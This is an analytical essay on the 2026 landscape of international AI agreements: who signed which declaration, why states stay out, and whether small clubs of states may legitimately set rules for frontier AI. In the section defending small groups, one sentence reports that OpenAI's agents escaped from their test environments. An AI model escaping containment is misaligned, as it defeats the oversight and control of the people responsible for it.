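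Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He also announced a joint statement on AI opportunity, which the United States and 34 other countries signed, and argued that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The statement has 35 signatories, compared with the 20 governments behind the Call for Control. Australia belongs to Pax Silica and its prime minister supported the Call, so a government can support both efforts.

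The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November were the original seven, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had been excluded eleven months earlier. They met at what the State Department called a founders' retreat, which may explain why most of the 24 were missing.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reproduces parts of the text and of the State Department's release. The signatories treat economic security as fundamental to national security and seek to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The ten promised to strengthen enforcement of national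 policies on both, depend less on single suppliers, and cooperate against economic coercion and "non-market" practices. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security.

The text refers to the era of "Super Intelligence", but it is about who gets hold of the technology. A signatory could keep every promise in it while its companies released untested models. It therefore serves a different purpose from the Paris Declaration, which was signed six days earlier. Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both.

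The funding commitments are uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. The publication could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also described a commitment of up to $50 million for a cargo verification system, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing showed estimated funding of $0. The system would use AI to assess shipment risk and speed qualifying cargo through customs.

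Such a system could affect countries and companies that never joined. Exporters outside the trusted group might face slower customs checks, and firms that the system wrongly flags would need some way to appeal. The pilot would run in Panama, which signed the first Pax Silica declaration but is not among the San Francisco ten that signed the newer text. In the Philippines, critics suggested that a planned Pax Silica industrial hub could erode Manila's jurisdiction. Helberg responded to that concern in an interview with Seth (2026), in *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*.

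The San Francisco text does not name China, but *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, read the declaration as an attempt to exclude the country. It called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" and argued that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". The complaint about exclusivity is well founded, since the American letter asked partners to choose. The complaint about governance is misplaced, because the ten signatories made rules about their own supply chains and did not claim to govern AI for the world. It would apply better to a body of 37 states with "global governance" among its aims.

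### Whose name each group uses

The four texts differ most in how far their claims reach beyond their signatories.

| Text | Signatories | How they describe themselves | Whom they claim to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, July 2026 | 29 at the ceremony, 37 by the end of July | An independent intergovernmental organisation | "All humanity" |
| US-China statements, September 2026 | 2 | Two governments | Nobody else, on AI |
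| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 24 by June 2026 | Governments with a shared commitment | "Our peoples" |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | "Aligned partners" | "Our peoples" |

Ten governments that say they act "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples" cannot be accused of posing as the international community, so the American-led texts escape the usual criticism. This modest wording does not reduce the governments' power over other countries, which may depend on the chips, ports and software that the group protects. Critics of American dominance would do better to ask whom the pact harms than whether it misuses the phrase "international community".

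China makes the larger claim. In addition to the appeal to "all humanity", the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented the organisation as a response to "the call of the Global South" for help in closing the digital divide. The Group of 77 did press for help with capacity throughout the talks on the UN panel, and governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue. But these governments were asking the UN for help, which does not mean they wanted a new body in Shanghai.

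The claim that the Global South supports the organisation is open to the same numerical objection as claims about the international community. At most 33 of the 37 signatories are developing countries, while the Group of 77 has more than 130 members. Roughly three-quarters of the states in whose name China offered the organisation had not joined it by the end of July. Bletchley had a smaller share, 28 of 193 countries, but its signatories did not say that the rest of the world had called for their summit.

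A defender of China could point out that speaking for the international community usually means telling a dissenter that everyone else disagrees with it, as Western governments did to Iran, whereas speaking for the Global South usually means asking richer countries for money or a share in decisions. Such requests put no pressure on a developing country that disagrees. This makes the second claim less dangerous, but not more accurate. China is also an unusual spokesman for countries short of AI, since it has the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power and its companies want to sell to them.

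The UN's scientific panel found that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access. Members' influence over decisions is therefore a better test of the organisation than its membership. If it gave Laos and Tanzania cheap models but left decisions to Beijing, it would narrow the gap in access but not in influence. China could respond by publishing the voting rules, and losing a vote to its partners would be even stronger evidence of their influence.

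Other governments also claim to speak for the Global South. Since 2023 India has hosted "Voice of Global South" summits without inviting China. In 2024 Russia presented its amendment to the Pact for the Future as a defence of the Global South, but the African Group moved to drop it. India has since signed the San Francisco Declaration, and about seven in ten of the people whose prosperity the signatories promised to defend are Indian. A large part of the Global South therefore belongs to an American-led pact that Chinese newspapers describe as a circle of exclusion.

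## Which states stay out, and why

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts appointed by the secretary-general, checked which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none. All but one of the 118 are in Africa, Asia, the Pacific, Latin America or the Caribbean.

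### What the participation counts measure

The sample runs from 2019 to 2024. It consists of the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries; the G20's AI principles; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention; a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that 14 states and the EU launched in 2020; a G7 ministers' statement; the Bletchley Declaration; and the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

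Only G7 members adopted the G7 statement, so including it meant that no other country could be party to all seven texts. Without it, nine countries are party to all the others, and the two additions are almost certainly Australia and Türkiye. China was party to only two of the seven, the G20 principles and Bletchley. Türkiye therefore ranks far above China, so the number of texts a country has joined is a poor guide to its influence over AI.

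The total of 118 also depends on the sample. Every Western state counts as a participant, even Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, because members of the Council of Europe had seats in its drafting group. The experts left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) records that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. Including a text with that much support would have reduced the number of African non-participants from 48 to at most six, and the total from 118 to at most 76. The experts were not wrong to omit the declaration, since it came after their count and covers one continent. But the 118 states were missing from agreements that mostly rich countries had started, and this doesn't mean they took no part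 in international work on AI.

The advisory body was also advocating a UN scientific panel and a UN policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly later created. It accepted that selective groups are understandable at an early stage, but argued that they undermine their own aims, because compatible rules and a shared science of AI need wide participation. Its best evidence is that the main initiatives paid little attention to access to computing power, training data and AI in armed conflict, which matter greatly to the regions missing from them.

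A Chinese ranking also suggests a small inner circle. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a team led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares 40 countries. Its table covers five government activities: Bletchley, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the first two REAIM texts on military AI, and the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. It credits six countries with all five: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report Zeng co-led for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes them as the only countries to have signed all five key declarations and initiatives. But one of the five was a meeting of safety institutes, which few governments had. Counting only the four texts, Germany and the Netherlands also qualify, for a total of eight countries.

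The table's ticks for military AI also look incomplete. It lists eight of its 40 countries as endorsers of the second REAIM text, which more than 60 countries endorsed. If that were right, more than 50 endorsers would have to come from outside a sample that includes most of western Europe. The sample's only African country is South Africa, so it leaves out Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, all of which signed at Bletchley. The index is more useful for showing that rich countries are missing from lists too. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Poland, Portugal and Sweden signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul ministerial text in their own names.

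Counting signatures can also hide who helped to write a text. By July 2025 the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, had 16 signatories. Okolo and Raji find no country of the Global Majority among them, although Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to draft it. The advisory body counted these five as participants because it looked at the drafting group rather than the signatories. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in starting an agreement, not just signing what others have drafted. By that standard, the five Latin American states were more involved in the convention than most African signatories have been in the summit declarations.

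Natorski finds that at the UN, where no state needs an invitation, the sponsors of the two 2024 AI resolutions tended to divide between North and South. That describes the original sponsors well, but 104 states eventually sponsored both texts. The division is still partly visible in two "groups of friends", informal caucuses that promote the resolutions. The United States and Morocco lead a group of about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead a group of about 80.

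Natorski also describes consistent opposition from Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others, but his table of votes fully supports this only for Russia. The table lists three Assembly votes on weapons and military AI in 2023 and 2024. Russia voted against all three, Belarus and North Korea each voted against two and abstained on one, and Iran abstained on all three. India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and abstained on the next a year later, so it opposed one of these texts more strongly than Iran opposed any of them.

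### The main texts side by side

In the table, "out" means that a state's name is missing from the list, whatever the reason. Votes appear in the order yes, no, abstained.

| Text | Signatories or votes | United States | China | Russia | India | EU states | African states | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 | Signed | Signed | Out | Signed | 6 | 3 | October 2024 |
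| US-led UN resolution | 123 sponsors, no vote | Led | Sponsor | Not a sponsor | Sponsor | Nearly all | 22 | March 2024 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Out | Signed | 5 | 3 | May 2024 |
| China-led UN resolution | 143 sponsors, no vote | Sponsor | Led | Sponsor | Not a sponsor | Nearly all | 39 | July 2024 |
| Paris Statement | 61 | Refused | Signed | Out | Signed | 27 | At least 7 | 2025 |
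| UN vote on military AI | 167–5–5 | No | Almost certainly yes | No | Yes | None against | Burundi against | 1 December 2025 |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | No | Abstained | No | Abstained | France against | Burundi and Central African Republic against | 1 December 2025 |
| A Coruña text on military AI | 45 | Out | Out | Out | Out | 22 | 4 | 2026 |
| UN vote on the scientific panel | 117–2–2 | No | Yes | Yes | Not opposed | None opposed | Tunisia abstained | 12 February 2026 |
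| New Delhi Declaration | 89 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Host | 27 | 12 | 24 February 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 37 | Out | Led | Signed | Not named as a signatory | 0 | 13 | 31 July 2026 |
| Call for Control | 20 | Out | Out | Out | Out | 8 | 2 | 22 September 2026 |
| Paris Declaration | 9, and 9 companies | Out | Out | Out | Out | 3 | 1 | November 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Led | Out | Out | Signed | 0 | 0 | 15 November 2026 |

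The New Delhi declaration is the only one of these texts that the United States, China, Russia and India all signed. Outside the UN, fewer than a quarter of Africa's 54 states joined any one initiative. The Chinese organisation had the most, with 13.

The EU column rises from 5 at the Seoul summit to 27 at the Paris summit because more members signed in their own names alongside the Union. The 21 EU states missing from the Bletchley list had not refused to sign.

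States missing from one group often belong to a rival one. Lingua Sinica's *China and 28 Nations Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* names Indonesia and Pakistan among the founders of the Chinese organisation. Indonesia had signed the four main summit declarations, and Pakistan had endorsed the A Coruña text. States therefore can't be divided into members of one camp and absentees from the other.

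### Three texts and four yardsticks

The panel vote, the New Delhi declaration and the Paris Declaration all date from 2026. Their order changes with the measure of support.

| Yardstick | Panel vote | New Delhi Declaration | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the UN's 193 members | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Share of world population | At most 95% | More than 50% | 4% |
| States from Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, out of 141 | At least 67 | At most 60 | 3 |
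| Governments of the two main hosts of frontier developers | China | China and the United States | Neither |

The ranking is clear by number of states but uncertain by population. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* lists the four states that voted no or abstained, which together have about 5 per cent of the world's people. Another 72 states cast no vote. If India, with nearly 18 per cent, was one of them, the yes votes represented at most 77 per cent of humanity. The New Delhi declaration's share is more certain because its endorsers include India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Russia, Japan and the EU, which together have more than half of the world's people.

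The UN's Western and Eastern European groups have 52 members, and two of them, the United States and Ukraine, did not vote for the panel. At least 67 of its 117 votes therefore came from the other three regional groups. At least 29 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text belong to the two mostly European groups, so at most 60 belong to the other three. The panel therefore had wider support outside Europe and its allies than the New Delhi text, even though the summit in India set out to speak to the developing world. Support in Africa is harder to judge because Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, to which most African states belong, and the UN's summary records no African delegation speaking for itself. The Paris Declaration has three signatories from outside the two mostly European groups (Bahrain, Japan and Sierra Leone) and none from Latin America or Eastern Europe.

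New Delhi comes first on the fourth yardstick because the American and Chinese governments both endorsed it, while the American government voted against the panel. The Paris Declaration comes last on every yardstick if only states count, but it is the only one of the three that developers signed. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) describes Canada as joining "other countries and major developers". If the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft count as the presence of frontier developers, Paris moves from last to first, although Google and Meta did not sign.

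An official can therefore accurately describe either the panel or New Delhi as the widest agreement of the year. The right measure depends on what makes rules legitimate, which is a separate dispute.

### Reasons for staying out

Governments rarely explain why they did not sign a declaration. The best-documented reason is opposition to global governance as such, which the United States has given repeatedly since at least September 2025. Its 2026 signatures are consistent with that reason. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention governance, and led the San Francisco Declaration, which covers the signatories' own supply chains. Russia's objection is narrower. It voted for a panel with a Russian expert on it but wants each state to regulate AI at home. Natorski calls this position sovereignist and finds it in the negotiations on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics,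 which all the members adopted after Russia and Iran tried to obstruct it.

A government may decline to sign a text because it is too strong or because it is too weak, and the list of signatories doesn't show which. Some governments found the A Coruña text on military AI too concrete, while Britain said the Paris Statement of 2025 was too unclear. Britain's complaint is unusual because governments that want stronger rules generally sign weak ones too. Türkiye, for instance, wants a binding UN convention and still supported the Call for Control.

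States sometimes stay out over a single detail. Ukraine supported the scientific panel but abstained because of one nominee. Natorski, citing a press report, attributes the American and British refusals in Paris to the mention of "inclusive and sustainable" AI, words that are in the statement's title. If the report is right, the statement lost two of the most important signatures over two adjectives. Britain itself cited global governance and national security, and this first-hand account deserves more weight than the press report in explaining Britain's refusal. The American government gave no reason at the time.

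Alliances explain some absences, but observers can attribute too many to them. In the December 2025 vote on nuclear command, many of the abstainers were allies of nuclear-armed states. On autonomous weapons, however, Natorski's table shows that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained on Austria's 2024 resolution. The United States voted for it, so they were not following Washington. They are all close to Russia or at war with it, and may not want limits on weapons they might need. Four of the five EU members that later did not endorse the A Coruña text are among these six, which suggests that they were concerned about their own defence rather than responding to American pressure. Romania complicates this explanation, because it abstained in 2024 but endorsed the A Coruña text.

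Fear of losing access to technology is plausible but difficult to prove. None of the governments missing from these texts gave it as a reason, and one that depended on a foreign supplier would hardly advertise the fact. The evidence is indirect:

- The State Department prepared a letter in 2026 telling partners to choose between the American coalition and China's framework.
- At the Global Dialogue in July, the secretary-general called for locked-in access to AI for developing countries, as Tanner and colleagues report.
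- The World Internet Conference says that, relative to income per person, core AI computing equipment often costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much as it costs developed ones.
- Okolo and Raji describe a wider dependence, in which poorer countries have to adopt systems that companies elsewhere designed for other conditions.

The same fear could equally lead a government to join an agreement. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an initiative against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Countries outside such an arrangement have reason to worry about what its members will sell them. India was left out when the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and joined two months later at the New Delhi summit. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and the Chinese groups, which is another way to protect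 its access.

Other states are absent without having made any decision about the text. Hosts chose the participants at Bletchley and at the Paris meeting of November 2026, and most governments were invited to neither. Some governments have too few officials to take part even when they are allowed to. Natorski lists differences in diplomatic capacity among the reasons for uneven participation at the UN. He also notes that many Caribbean countries are missing from Latin America's intergovernmental group on AI, although they attended the summit that led to it. Cost and staffing are likelier explanations than disapproval, because the group concerns their own region and they needed nobody's permission to continue.

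The Pacific is an even clearer case. None of the 14 developing countries that Okolo and Raji list there had a separate framework for governing AI by mid-2025, though Fiji planned to have one by 2027 and Papua New Guinea was drafting one. Governments were concentrating on connectivity and basic digital services. Seven Pacific island states sponsored neither of the UN's AI resolutions in 2024. Ministries with no official responsible for AI have no one to read or negotiate drafts.

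The World Internet Conference gives three broader reasons for the low participation of developing countries. Nothing binds the major powers, so they can dominate a process or abandon it. Rich countries set standards first, which raises the cost of taking part later. And developing countries bear much of the burden of compliance but have hardly any influence on decisions. These reasons fit the complaints that Pakistan and Barbados made at the UN in September 2026. They explain less about Argentina, which objects to regulation by any government, or about states that were not invited.

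A state can also lose its vote in the General Assembly if its unpaid dues exceed the limit in Article 19 of the UN Charter, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. At the meeting that appointed the AI panel, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to fall below the limit. A state above the limit may support a resolution, or even have sponsored it, without being able to vote for it.

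### Which silences can be read as dissent

A state that votes no rejects the text, though not always its purpose, as the nuclear vote showed. An abstention needs an explanation before anyone can use it as evidence of a state's view. Ukraine's abstention on the panel would have looked like doubt about the UN's role if Ukraine had not explained it in a speech. Tunisia's abstention may reflect such doubt or something else.

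Governments that attend a summit and leave without signing are harder to interpret. They had the text and the opportunity to sign, so their decision not to means more than that of a government that did not attend. At least 40 of the governments at A Coruña and about 29 of those in New Delhi have not endorsed the texts. But some governments are slow to sign. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration eleven months after the summit. One refusal also does not predict the next. Ritchie and colleagues point out that China did not rule out taking part in future when it declined to sign in Seoul, and it signed in Paris nine months later. An unexplained refusal by an attending government is evidence of reluctance about that text on that date.

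A state's absence from an Assembly vote is, by itself, almost no evidence of its position. More members missed the panel vote than missed the other votes compared here, so a few of the 72 absent members may have stayed away on purpose, perhaps to avoid annoying the United States, but a count of absences cannot identify which. A delegation's other acts are better evidence, and most of the 72 had sponsored an AI resolution in 2024.

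If a state was not invited, its absence from a text is not evidence of its view. Similarly, when the UN General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote, the only usable evidence of dissent is a statement such as Russia's on the Pact for the Future.

These distinctions greatly reduce the number of known dissenters. Seventy-six UN members did not vote for the scientific panel, but only the United States is known to have opposed it on principle. The United States is also the clearest dissenter among the 184 members that did not sign the Paris Declaration. Its treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but it did not publicly explain why it didn't sign, so the evidence of dissent is what American officials had said at the UN in September.

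## Whether a few states may legitimately set rules for frontier AI

Few governments openly oppose the frontier AI texts, but most have not agreed to them, and silence does not give the signatories authority over the rest. Whether a small group of states can acquire such authority is disputed, partly because lawyers, philosophers and governments judge legitimacy by different standards.

### Standards for judging a rule-maker

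International lawyers usually start from state consent, under which a rule binds a state because its government accepted it. Agreements among a few states easily meet this standard, since the members consent and the agreement binds nobody else. The standard's weakness is that it gives every signature the same weight, including those of unelected governments and of poor countries that were in no position to refuse.

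Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that almost any decision may affect almost anyone, so the principle would give a say to a very large number of people. Robert Nozick had objected in 1974 with the example of a woman who has four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all four deeply, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a narrower principle that gives a say only to people whom a rule commands or coerces. If OpenAI promises to install shutdown mechanisms, that affects people in Barbados, mostly for the better, but commands none of them, so they would have a say only under the broader principle. They would have a say under both if a rule allowed foreign hospitals to buy only certified models, because it would restrict them directly.

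The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two kinds of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation, when people accept a decision because they helped make it. Output legitimacy comes from results, when an institution solves problems that people could not solve separately. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, whose decisions are remote from its voters. He thought results could justify its authority over a limited range of problems where people share an interest, but were a poor basis for policies that take from some people and give to others.

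In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging whether global bodies are legitimate. They thought state consent was too weak a test, for the reasons above, and global democracy was unattainable for now. Their standard combines the consent of democratic states with conditions on how an institution behaves and how much outsiders can find out about it.

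### The case for small groups

Few states host frontier developers, and an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of those developers. The review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) adds that governments control markets, infrastructure and key supplies such as chips, but a small number of firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. Chesterman complains that books on AI governance are full of things "we" should do, when the actors with power hold different kinds of it and may have little reason to use it for a common end.

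This argument works well for a group made up of Washington, Beijing and the leading companies, but poorly for the existing groups, because neither government supported the Call for Control or signed the Paris Declaration. Supporters of those texts need to argue instead that somebody has to start.

Speed is part of that defence. Norway and Finland published the Call about two months after OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, whereas the UN's scientific panel published its first report about ten months after the General Assembly created it. But an appeal takes less time to publish than a scientific report under any procedure. At Seoul in 2024, a small group of ministers planned to produce risk thresholds and never did. Small groups agree on texts quickly, but there is much less evidence that they quickly carry out what they agree.

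Defenders of clubs also argue that a rule binding only its makers needs nobody else's consent. This is legally correct, and it is persuasive when members restrain themselves, as the developers in Paris did when they promised to be able to shut down their own models. The argument is weaker when members agree on what to withhold from others. If ten countries keep advanced chips from buyers they distrust, the rule binds only the ten, but much of the burden falls on the buyers. Most of the Paris Declaration is closer to the first kind of rule, and the San Francisco Declaration, which promises to protect sensitive technology, is closer to the second.

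### What outsiders stand to lose

Opponents of club rules reply that the risks of frontier AI fall on people who have no seat in the club. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, Guterres described an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). He was complaining about how fast companies deploy the technology, which they do whether or not a club exists. The all-affected principle therefore counts more strongly against unregulated development than against nine governments trying to restrain it. If the club's rules make a model safer, outsiders gain some protection even though they had no say.

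That reply addresses the dangers of AI but not access to it. Pakistan fears gatekeeping, in which the countries already ahead write rules that keep others behind, and on this issue members and outsiders have opposed interests. By Scharpf's reasoning, good results could justify a club that prevents models from escaping human control, because nearly everyone wants that, but they could not justify letting the same club decide who may train a large model.

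Early rules also tend to spread to other countries, and Okolo and Raji call the spread of EU standards beyond Europe the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in the EU often follow its rules everywhere, and other governments copy them, as happened with the EU's data protection law. Critics worry that copied rules fit badly in countries with different economies, social norms and capacity to enforce them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy shows that other governments would have included different concerns. Besides bias and data protection, the African governments listed electronic waste, data centres' water use, unemployment and the loss of native knowledge, whereas the signatories in Paris concentrated on evaluation, incidents and security.

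A country can add its own rules to an imported standard, so it gives up only part of its control. If the groups of governments that write these standards disbanded, poorer countries would not necessarily write them instead. Okolo and Raji note that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu already set standards in practice through the systems they build. Barbados has even less influence over a company's engineers than over a group of governments.

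The complaint that hosts set the agenda is harder to answer. Kenya and Chile signed at Bletchley, but the hosts had already chosen frontier safety as the subject. When India hosted, the subject became access to AI. Guterres told that summit that AI's future "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" or left to a few billionaires (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). The difference between the Bletchley and New Delhi texts shows how much the host's choice of subject shapes a declaration, and invited states do not make that choice.

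### One treaty that widened and one group that stayed contested

Defenders of clubs often cite treaties that started with few members. Chesterman calls the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on 16 September 1987. It took effect in January 1989, after ratification by states that consumed more than two-thirds of the world's supply of these chemicals, and every UN member had joined by 2009.

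The founders of the Montreal Protocol began by promising to cut their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Developing countries that used very little could wait ten years before applying the controls. Even so, China and India stayed out at first, because switching to substitutes would cost money and rich countries had caused most of the damage. In London in 1990 the parties created a fund, which the richer members pay for, to cover those costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

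The parties also changed how they vote on tighter controls, which bind every member. Under the 1987 text, the required two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, so the big users could block a change. Since the London amendment, it has had to include a majority of the developing parties and a majority of the others. Countries that joined late therefore got money and an equal say in later rules. They also faced pressure, because the Protocol restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made the treaty hard to ignore even for countries it did not legally bind.

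The Montreal Protocol supports rule-making by small groups of states less than its short list of first signatories suggests. The UN Environment Programme convened the talks and any state could attend, so those first countries acted within an open process. The problem was also easier than AI, because governments could count the chemicals, a limited number of companies made them, and substitutes were within reach. On AI, Chesterman finds no consensus about the problem and even less willingness to act together.

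The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a more exclusive start. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporters (Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany) met privately in London in 1975 to agree on conditions for selling nuclear technology. They published their guidelines in 1978. China joined in 2004, and by 2013 the group had 48 members, a quarter of the world's states.

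Supporters of the Nuclear Suppliers Group credit it with making nuclear weapons harder to acquire. Developing countries have long objected that it restricts peaceful technology, and that countries buying reactors must accept conditions set by the sellers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can keep an applicant out. In 2008, after India agreed to follow guidelines it had not helped to write, members exempted it from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan both applied to join in 2016 but have not been admitted, largely because China objects to admitting states that have not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

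Both memberships grew several times over, so growth alone does not establish a group's legitimacy. The ozone treaty was open to any state that accepted its terms, and it paid poorer members to comply. The suppliers' rules mainly restrict what others can buy, and existing members decide who joins. A frontier AI club would resemble the ozone treaty if it limited its own developers and let any government join on known terms. If it mainly controlled exports of chips and models, it could expect the kind of argument the suppliers have faced for fifty years.

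### Buchanan and Keohane's conditions, applied

Buchanan and Keohane wrote about standing institutions with a right to rule, so their test does not easily fit a declaration. Applying it to the Paris Declaration means treating the 18 signatories as one body. The test fits the UN's Global Dialogue more easily, though the Dialogue makes no rules. The table lists the conditions and the result for each.

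| Condition | Paris Declaration | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic states continue to consent | Most of the nine governments are democracies; the United States, home to four of the nine companies, did not sign | No state asked for a vote in 2025; the United States has since objected |
| It does not persistently violate basic human rights | Met | Met |
| It brings benefits that states could not get alone or from a feasible alternative | Unproven | Partly met |
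| Its conduct matches its stated aims and procedures | Too early to judge, with few procedures to check | Mostly met |
| Outsiders can get information, hold it to account and press for changes | Not met | Met for information, weak on accountability |

Judged by consent, the Declaration is sound as a set of promises among its signatories, but it would fail as a standard for everyone because India, Brazil, Germany and many other democracies have not agreed to it. Every state went along with the Dialogue when the Assembly created it. The United States has since called it an overreach and took little part in its first meeting, sending an adviser but no minister. The Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact will give governments a formal chance to withdraw their consent.

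The Declaration's possible benefit is that developers made promises there, including the one on shutdown, that no General Assembly resolution contains. Whether it achieves more than national laws could depends on the companies keeping those promises. The Dialogue gives more governments a voice than any club, and it also heard from people outside government. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share. They found it unclear how far the UN would use the suggestions, and their main criticism is that the UN lacks the authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They also argue that most of the harms under discussion are already well documented.

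The fourth condition concerns hypocrisy. The Dialogue held the inclusive discussion its mandate called for, although Aneja and Gupta say that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing. The mandate excludes military uses but not domestic surveillance. The signatories in Paris promised "strict compliance" with rigorous standards but left outside evaluation to existing arrangements. If companies go on as before, their practice will fall far short of that promise.

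The Declaration does worst on information. The signatories set no reporting date and created no office that an outsider could ask. On 30 November the British MP Liam Byrne told Prime Minister Andy Burnham that Anthropic, one of the nine companies, had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but the Declaration gives the public no way to find out which ones do. The Dialogue had a public scientific report and a published summary, but it was weak on accountability. Aneja and Gupta found that the discussions and the scientific report seldom identified which companies or governments were responsible for the harms they described.

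The Dialogue scores highest, mainly because it attempts less. A forum that cannot give orders needs little authority, and the same scores would not justify letting it license models. The Paris signatories could improve their scores with fairly little effort by publishing dated reports on each promise and letting outsiders question them.

### Objections to the universal route

The most obvious difficulty with leaving the rules to the UN is that each state has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population. The 97 least populous members have under 4 per cent of the world's people but form a majority, so in principle they could outvote all the others, including India, China and the United States. Majorities on AI have been quite different in practice, and the 117 votes for the scientific panel included those of China and most of Europe. The Assembly also cannot bind its members on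 such matters, so unequal representation would become a serious problem only if the Assembly gained the power to make law. One remedy is a double majority, as in the ozone treaty. A rule on frontier AI could require a majority of all parties and a majority of the states that host developers.

Many governments do not represent their people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. Buchanan and Keohane therefore ask for the consent of democratic states. Applied strictly, that standard would make China's consent unnecessary, so it does not help with rules that need China's compliance. Small groups can have the same problem, since Bahrain, a monarchy, signed in Paris. An unelected government may still defend its citizens' interests against foreigners, for instance on access to medicine or computing power, even if it neglects their rights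 at home.

The UN is also slow. Its expert talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty in nine years. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions have needed a crisis, such as the world wars that led to the League of Nations and the UN. He accepts that swift action is sometimes possible, citing the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed about nine months after formal talks began. The Stack, a technology news site, called the pace of the UN's work on AI unprecedented for the organisation but noted that the UN has very limited power to enforce its decisions. The delays on autonomous weapons came mostly from the consensus rule, which let military powers block a treaty, and a small club that included those powers would meet the same refusal.

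The most fundamental objection comes from the United States, which says that it will not cede authority over AI to international bodies. The principle is that officials who restrict American companies should answer to American voters, who can remove them, whereas no electorate can remove the General Assembly. In 1999 the democratic theorist Robert Dahl similarly doubted that international organisations could ever be democratic, because he thought ordinary citizens could not control decisions made so far from them. Burnham starts from nearly the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion. In the press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" and concluded that governments should agree on common rules.

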